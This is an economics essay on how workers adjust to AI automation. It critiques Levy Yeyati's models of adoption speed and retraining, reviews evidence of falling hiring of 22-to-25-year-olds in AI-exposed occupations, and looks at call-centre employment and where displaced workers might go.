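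These results show who took the new jobs in growing occupations, but not what happened to incumbents who couldn't take them. Everyone in the model works with one technology or the other, so a clerk who can't switch loses pay but never becomes unemployed. The samples also exclude women, and therefore most typists and telephone operators.

The occupations that are growing could be very different from the jobs office workers do today. BLS expects healthcare support to grow faster than any other broad group of occupations, at 13.3 per cent by 2035, and the number of nurse practitioners to grow by 41 per cent. Customer service representatives are used to dealing with worried people but have little other preparation for nursing. If AI also creates work similar to what clerks already do, incumbents could move much sooner, as many printers did when the Linotype arrived.

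### Adoption speed in a model of retraining

In *Too fast to adjust*, the economist Eduardo Levy Yeyati models what happens to people who can't move straight into new work. Automation eventually replaces a fixed share of jobs, whatever its speed. It starts slowly, speeds up and then levels off:

*progress per year = κ × a × (1 − a)*

where *a* is the share of the planned automation already complete and κ (kappa) is the speed of adoption. Displaced workers join a pool. Each year a share ρ (rho) of the pool retrains and finds non-routine work, while another share gives up and never works again:

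*share giving up = μ₀ + μ₁ × (newly displaced ÷ newly retrained) − μ₂ × pay in non-routine work*

This share can't fall below zero, and the μs are constants. People give up more often when new arrivals outnumber those who retrain, or when the jobs they might retrain for pay badly.

In Levy Yeyati's illustrative example, automation replaces 35 per cent of jobs, with a speed parameter of 0.15 in the slow case and 0.60 in the fast case. The replacement takes about 29 years to go from 10 to 90 per cent complete in the slow case and about seven in the fast case. At the peak, about 1.3 per cent of the whole workforce loses its job each year in the slow case and 5.3 per cent in the fast case.

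Faster adoption raises peak unemployment and permanently pushes more people out of work, although it displaces the same number in total. It also lowers non-routine pay at first, because retrained workers arrive together. Later, pay is higher than under slow adoption because fewer people are left to do the work, so rising wages could hide some of the damage. Levy Yeyati concludes that firms automate faster than is best for society because they ignore the effect on other displaced workers. The best speed of adoption is higher when there is more capacity to retrain workers.

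### How well the assumptions hold

The model leaves out ordinary departures, which makes slow adoption look worse than it is. The number of people in jobs that automation will replace must fall by a share κ × *a* each year. If about 11 per cent leave each year anyway and nobody replaces them, slow adoption requires no dismissals until roughly three-quarters of the automation is complete, while fast adoption requires them after about a fifth. Including ordinary departures would reduce the total number displaced but strengthen the argument that speed matters.

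The model also assumes that displaced people can return to work only by retraining. At the illustrative rate of 20 per cent a year, no more than about a quarter of the people displaced over three years would be back in work at the end of that period. Among Americans who lost long-held jobs in 2023–25, 66 per cent were back in work by January 2026. Some had returned to routine jobs, which might not be available after widespread automation, but others had presumably found different work without taking a retraining course.

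The limit on retraining capacity is weaker in the equations than in Levy Yeyati's description. The number of people who retrain each year is ρ times the number waiting, so a pool twice as large produces twice as many retrained workers. Training places never run out. Nor does a longer queue itself make more people give up, because the number waiting cancels out:

*exits due to congestion = μ₁ × [newly displaced ÷ (ρ × waiting)] × waiting = (μ₁ ÷ ρ) × newly displaced*

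With illustrative values of 0.12 for μ₁ and 0.20 for ρ, these exits equal 60 per cent of the newly displaced at any speed, before accounting for pay, which reduces the number. When all workers are alike, speed changes the total only because it affects pay and because the share of workers who give up can't fall below zero. A model with a fixed number of training places would test the idea more directly.

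Some people who stop working later return. In Denmark, retraining moved injured workers from disability benefits into full-time jobs. The total amount of automation may also depend on how fast it happens, because cheaper products can raise demand and create work, as cheaper typesetting did.

Levy Yeyati cites Ford's adoption of the moving assembly line in 1913–14, when annual staff turnover reached 370 percent, as a case of change happening faster than the local labour market could adjust. But turnover that high suggests that workers could easily find other jobs. It is better evidence that they disliked the assembly line than that they could not find work.

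### An older workforce

*Too Old to Adjust* (Levy Yeyati, 2026) divides displaced workers into young and old. Old workers retrain at 60 per cent of the rate of young ones and are more likely to give up. An older pool produces more permanent exits even if training capacity stays the same, and fast adoption widens the gap. The best speed of adoption is lower when more of the displaced workers are old.

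The direction of this result follows from the assumptions, but the numbers are unreliable. A younger pool of displaced workers should allow a faster speed, yet the paper's best speed falls from 0.28 when 55 per cent of them are young to 0.263 when 75 per cent are. At a speed of 0.28, automation would take about 16 years to go from 10 to 90 per cent.

The model has no retirement, so someone who stops working at 62 counts as a loss in every later year, including those after 65. Levy Yeyati also gives each older person's exit one and a half times the weight of a younger person's. If we counted only the years up to 65 and used the model's discount rate of 4 per cent, leaving work at 62 would count as a loss of about 2.8 discounted years of work, compared with about 19 for leaving at 30. Older workers may suffer more from losing a job, but that could hardly justify ignoring so large a difference.

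In the model, the German coal miners who left with an allowance and then a pension would count as permanent exits, the most costly outcome, although their age made the decline easier. Levy Yeyati leaves the choice to retire for later work and lists testable predictions, such as more permanent exits in countries that had an older workforce in routine jobs when they adopted AI.

The argument is stronger for workers in their late forties and early fifties. They are too young for most early-retirement schemes, have 10 to 20 working years left, and are among the least likely to leave an occupation voluntarily.

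## Who is adjusting in occupations exposed to AI

People trying to enter occupations exposed to AI have been the first affected. Since 2022, employers have hired fewer young people into these occupations, while most incumbents seem to have kept their jobs. It is less certain how much of this is due to AI. Call centres are a partial exception, because their total employment is falling and there is some evidence of where their former workers go.

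### The gap among workers aged 22 to 25

The most detailed American evidence comes from the payroll company ADP. In *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026) studied firms that used ADP in every month from January 2021 to June 2026, with 3.5 to 5 million full-time employees a month. They ranked occupations by how far large language models could take over their tasks, and divided the ranking into five groups.

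Between November 2022, when ChatGPT came out, and June 2026, the number of workers aged 22 to 25 in the two most exposed groups fell by 11 per cent. In the other three groups it rose by 10 per cent. The gap between them is

*1 − (0.89 ÷ 1.10) = 19 per cent*

Exposed occupations had 19 per cent fewer young workers than they would have had if they had kept pace with less exposed ones. By the same measure, the gap was 15 per cent in July 2025. There is no comparable gap among older workers, and the number of people aged 35 to 49 in the two most exposed groups grew by about 10 per cent.

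The 19 per cent is a gap between employment changes in more and less exposed occupations, not a count of lost jobs. In 2022, about 57 of every 100 young workers in the sample were in the two most exposed groups. If five people who would have entered those occupations take less exposed jobs instead, employment falls from 57 to 52 in the exposed occupations and rises from 43 to 48 in the others. The gap is then 18 per cent, although everyone has a job.

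Would-be entrants don't seem to have crowded into less exposed jobs at these firms, however. If they had, the number of young people in those jobs should have grown faster than the number of older people, but growth there shows no clear pattern by age. The total number of workers aged 22 to 25 fell by 2 per cent, while every older age group grew. Some of the missing young people may have stayed in education or joined small firms, which the sample largely leaves out.

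Nearly everyone aged 22 to 25 in June 2026 had been between 18 and 22 in November 2022, so the gap is mostly a difference between two cohorts of entrants. Young workers already in these occupations in 2022 were in their late twenties by 2026. Among workers aged 26 to 30, employment in the two most exposed groups grew 5 to 9 percentage points less than in the least exposed group, though one of the estimates is not statistically significant. That smaller shortfall could reflect some incumbents leaving, as well as fewer people joining in their mid-twenties.

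### Fewer hires, and fewer departures too

Hiring accounts for the gap. Brynjolfsson and colleagues found that both hiring and separation rates have fallen since 2022 at all ages and levels of exposure. Among young workers, separations fell at least as much in highly exposed occupations as in the least exposed ones, whereas displacement should have raised them. But separations include resignations, so a fall in resignations could have hidden a rise in dismissals. The researchers also cite suggestive evidence that layoff rates rose among exposed, college-educated workers in California. The French Treasury's *Artificial Intelligence and Its Effects on Employment* (2026) reports that the first redundancies attributed to AI were mainly in finance and IT, and warns that some employers blame AI for redundancies they made for other reasons.

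Hosseini Maasoum and Lichtinger (2025), in *Generative AI as Seniority-Biased Technological Change*, used American résumés and job advertisements to compare firms that adopted AI with firms that didn't. They counted a firm as an adopter if it advertised for someone to integrate AI into its work. From the first quarter of 2023, junior employment at adopters fell sharply relative to other firms, mainly because adopters hired more slowly, while senior employment kept rising. The largest effects were in wholesale and retail trade. Few firms can have reorganised their work within four months of ChatGPT's release, so the early part of the fall may reflect what firms expected from AI, or other differences between adopters and non-adopters, rather than the use of AI itself.

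French employers have also cut hiring without increasing dismissals. In *Generative AI*, published by France's central bank in October 2026, Bergeaud, Bertheau and colleagues found that permanent hiring of young people had fallen more in exposed occupations since late 2022. Fewer contracts were also ending, and total employment at firms that reported heavy use of AI did not differ significantly from that at other firms. Le Monde Informatique's *IA générative* puts the shortfall at 75,000 permanent contracts a year among people aged 21 to 29.

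Total employment in an occupation can stay steady for years after employers stop hiring newcomers. Unemployment figures may not reflect the change, since a graduate who stays at university or takes a job in a shop is not unemployed. Irwin and Brown (2026), in *1m+ missing jobs*, suggest that AI's effects in the United States may therefore be appearing as slower hiring.

### Whether AI is the cause

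At about the same time as AI spread, interest rates rose from March 2022, technology firms cut back after hiring heavily during the pandemic, and many office jobs had moved partly to people's homes. Brynjolfsson and colleagues tested some of these changes as alternative explanations by comparing occupations with similar exposure to them. The table gives the difference in employment growth between the fifths of occupations most and least exposed to AI, for workers aged 22 to 25. The first column uses firms in the data from 2018, and the second uses firms in the data from 2021.

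| Adjusted for | Firms since 2018 | Firms since 2021 |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | −17.9 points | −19.3 points |
| Sensitivity to interest rates | −17.8 | −17.4 |
| Remote work | −15.2 | −18.5 |
| Share of graduates | −9.1 | −5.9 |
| All three | −8.0 | −5.1 |

Interest rates make little difference, partly because the most rate-sensitive occupations, such as construction, have little exposure to AI. The gap also kept widening long after rates peaked. But the measure of rate sensitivity comes from before 2020 and mostly reflects goods-producing industries, so it may miss some of the effect on office jobs.

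Earlier over-hiring explains some of the change in exposed occupations, but probably not the recent fall. These occupations gained about 13 percentage points relative to the least exposed between 2018–19 and mid-2020, and had lost that gain by November 2022. If firms were only reversing earlier over-hiring, the decline should have stopped then, but it continued for about another 17 points. Leaving out technology firms or computer occupations hardly changes the result.

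The argument over remote work is harder to settle. *The Broken Ladder*, a 2026 paper by Lambert and Schindler, covers 243 million new hires in the United States, Britain, Canada and Australia. According to Outsource Accelerator, the paper found that the junior share of new hires fell 8 to 11 points below its 2019 level in all four countries, and that remote work predicted the decline better than AI did. Firms may hire fewer novices when nobody is in the office to train them. Brynjolfsson and colleagues reply that young people also lost ground in exposed jobs that are hard to do from home, such as bank teller and receptionist. When they followed Lambert and Schindler's method as closely as possible with payroll data, AI exposure still predicted a fall in junior hiring. Some of the disagreement may come from how the two teams measured seniority, one by role and the other by age. In France,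 Journal du Net's *Les salariés en télétravail sont les premiers à être remplacés par l'IA* (2026) points out that the jobs people can do remotely also tend to be the easiest to automate, which makes the two effects harder to separate.

Hiring has also weakened in jobs with little exposure to AI, so AI is unlikely to be the only cause. *65 and Still Clocking In* (2026), by the workforce data company Revelio Labs, found that the average age of people starting new jobs had passed 42 by 2025. The company attributes this to slow growth and high interest rates, which make employers prefer experience. It also found that data analysts have become younger on average, which we would not expect if AI were closing every exposed occupation to newcomers.

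A general slowdown hurts young people most because they depend on being hired. It could also make them fare worse in exposed occupations than in others, since many exposed jobs require a degree and so recruit heavily from people in their early twenties. But Brynjolfsson and colleagues found a similar gap among jobs that don't require a degree, where this explanation is weaker.

Their own results are least secure when adjusted for education. Adjusting for the share of graduates in each occupation cuts the gap by half or more, and what remains is at best marginally significant. Employment of young people fell in most occupations with many graduates, whether or not AI could do much of the work. The pandemic may have left recent graduates less well prepared, or employers may have needed fewer of them for reasons unrelated to AI. But AI is good at the kind of knowledge people learn from books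 and courses, so adjusting for education may remove part of AI's effect. The least exposed occupations also barely overlap with the more exposed ones in their share of graduates, as none of the least exposed has more than 35 per cent.

The size of the gap is also uncertain because two data sources disagree. Among the youngest workers, the most exposed fifth of occupations fell behind the least exposed by 13.2 points between 2022 and 2024 in the ADP data, but by only 2.2 points in the American Community Survey, a large national survey, with a margin of error that includes zero. According to the researchers, the difference between the two figures is concentrated in education, health care and public administration, and part of it comes from revised survey weights. ADP's clients are also larger than average and employ more people in exposed occupations. The national shortfall is therefore probably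 well below 19 per cent.

The best evidence that AI is a cause comes from how people use it. Anthropic classifies conversations with its model Claude by whether the user hands over a task or works on it with the model. For each standard deviation increase in how often users hand over an occupation's tasks, employment of young workers grew 8 to 10 percentage points more slowly. The effect was at most about half as large at ages 26 to 30, and close to zero over 50. In occupations where people more often worked with the model, employment of workers over 40 grew slightly faster. Neither high interest rates nor remote work would obviously produce this pattern.

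### Pay in exposed occupations

If employers still wanted young recruits but young people were avoiding exposed occupations, starting pay there should include an obsolescence rent (extra pay for entering an occupation that is expected to decline), as teamsters' pay seems to have done before 1920. Brynjolfsson and colleagues found no clear relation between exposure and starting pay for young recruits, which suggests that employers' demand fell.

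Starting pay rose modestly faster for older recruits in exposed jobs, perhaps because employers wanted experienced people who could use AI. But among people who stayed with the same firm, real pay grew more slowly in exposed jobs, and not only for the young. These differences are small compared with the change in employment, and the data omit bonuses and shares, which matter most in well-paid exposed jobs. The losses in declining Norwegian and American occupations came mainly through slower pay growth over many years, so three and a half years of data can't rule out similar losses now.

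### Call centres

Call-centre workers are the closest current parallel to telephone operators. Revelio Labs' *After a Decade of Growth, Global Call Center Employment Is Shrinking* reports that worldwide employment is 5.3 per cent below its December 2023 peak. Employment has fallen year on year for eight quarters in a row, after rising year on year in every quarter since 2009. The decline began in rich countries. In middle-income countries, call-centre employment grew in step with other office work until ChatGPT appeared, then stalled or shrank while other office work kept growing.

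About 14 per cent of American customer service representatives leave the occupation each year, so employers could achieve a decline of about 2 per cent a year by not replacing about one in seven of them. Entry to the occupation also seems to have narrowed. According to SIEPR, an economic policy institute at Stanford, the number of young customer service representatives has dropped since 2022, while the number of older ones has been fairly stable or has grown.

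Revelio Labs also looked at where call-centre workers in middle-income countries went when they changed jobs. Only 10.8 per cent went into technical support, software and data, or managing customer accounts, where median pay was 7 to 13 per cent higher. Half went into other customer service, sales or office jobs, usually for less pay. Call-centre workers probably made many such moves before AI as well, so the figures alone don't show that AI has worsened their prospects. The figures also exclude people who found no other work.

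The Philippines, one of the main destinations for outsourcing this work, is still adding jobs. *PH contact center sector grows to 1.68 million workers despite AI expansion* (Quiambao, 2026) reports industry association figures of 1.62 million workers in 2024 and 1.68 million in 2025, with about 1.73 million expected in 2026. The association counts other outsourced business services as well as calls, so its total can grow while call-centre work shrinks. Companies may also be moving calls from rich countries to the Philippines for cheaper service, which could explain both the new jobs for Filipino agents and the lost jobs for American ones.

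Growth there is slowing, though. Ammachchi reports in *The Philippine Paradox* (2026) that the industry's export revenue is still rising while employment grows more slowly. The wider outsourcing industry has cut its best-case target for 2028 from 2.5 million workers to 2.14 million. The economist JC Punongbayan argues in The Straits Times' *AI was supposed to kill this industry* (2026) that the cut partly corrected an unrealistic goal, since the old target required growth of 9.6 per cent a year and the industry grew 3.7 per cent in 2025. American proposals to discourage offshoring could also make clients hesitate.

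Whether call-centre jobs last depends on how much more service customers want when it gets cheaper. Punongbayan cites a study in which AI assistance let support staff resolve 15 per cent more problems an hour. At that rate, a company needs 13 per cent fewer staff to resolve the same number of problems, but just as many if demand rises by 15 per cent. When the Linotype made typesetting faster, newspapers printed longer editions. *Where will call center workers go*, a post on the web forum LessWrong, argues that calls are different because customers need only so many answered. Few people will ring their bank more often because its costs have fallen. Emma Harrington, an economist at the University of Virginia, is more optimistic about poorer countries. She told Fortune that better language technology makes it easier to trade labour across borders, which would bring those countries work that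 companies now do at home.

### Whether the next jobs will be there

After the dial telephone arrived, young women who would have become operators found work as typists and waitresses. Young people who would have entered occupations exposed to AI could likewise find other work. DG Trésor notes that new jobs made up for those lost in earlier technological revolutions, and Brynjolfsson and colleagues found flat or rising employment where AI mainly helps people with their work. Young people can also choose other training before they start work.

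AI may leave far more young people needing other work than dial telephones did. Dial telephones eliminated switchboard jobs equal in number to 0.66 per cent of all young women. In the ADP sample, exposed occupations employed 57 per cent of young workers, and an 11 per cent fall in young employment there removed about 6 per cent of all young workers' jobs. That share is roughly ten times the switchboard figure, although the two have different bases and exposed occupations are overrepresented at ADP's clients. Growth in less exposed jobs made up for about two-thirds of the loss. Total employment at the same firms rose by 6 per cent, and if young employment had grown as fast, they would have employed about 8 per cent more young people than they did.

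The affected jobs also include those usually held by graduates. In the twentieth century, more schooling was the usual way out of a declining occupation, as it was for farmers' children. A longer education now often leads to exposed occupations, so school-leavers can't avoid them by studying harder. They would have to know which subjects will still be useful in ten years, and AI is changing too fast for anyone to be sure.

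The strongest reason to expect a different outcome is that AI may also do the jobs that displaced workers move into. The dial exchange replaced telephone operators, but it couldn't type a letter, so it didn't threaten typists' jobs. A call-centre worker who moves into sales or office administration today may be using the same AI system within a year, and may lose that job to it as well. New kinds of work offer less protection than before if AI can learn them as soon as they appear.

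People could still find work at tasks that AI can do, but the price of AI would limit their pay. If AI can answer a call for 50 cents and a person answers eight calls an hour, an employer has no reason to pay that person more than $4 an hour, unless customers will pay extra to speak to a human. The LessWrong post reports that consumers strongly prefer humans, and that several companies dismissed call-centre staff and soon rehired them. That preference might preserve many jobs in care, teaching and hospitality, but it protects workers less where customers never meet them, as in much of accounting and programming.

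According to Brookings' *Research on AI and the labor market*, Manning and Aguirre (2026) set out to identify which groups and places are most exposed to AI and which are more likely to adapt after losing jobs. Savings and qualifications help a displaced clerk adapt only if someone is hiring. An experienced administrator in a large city might look very adaptable when only one employer is cutting staff, but much less so when every office in the city is.

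Incumbents are safer for now partly because they have skills that AI has not yet learned from documents. Brynjolfsson and colleagues found that employment of experienced workers grew faster in occupations that rely on knowledge people gain through practice. But people usually gain that knowledge in junior jobs, by doing the simpler tasks that employers now give to AI. Punongbayan recommends paid apprenticeships to replace those jobs. An individual firm has little reason to pay for apprenticeships if its trainees can leave for a competitor, or if it expects that AI can do the senior work before the trainees finish.
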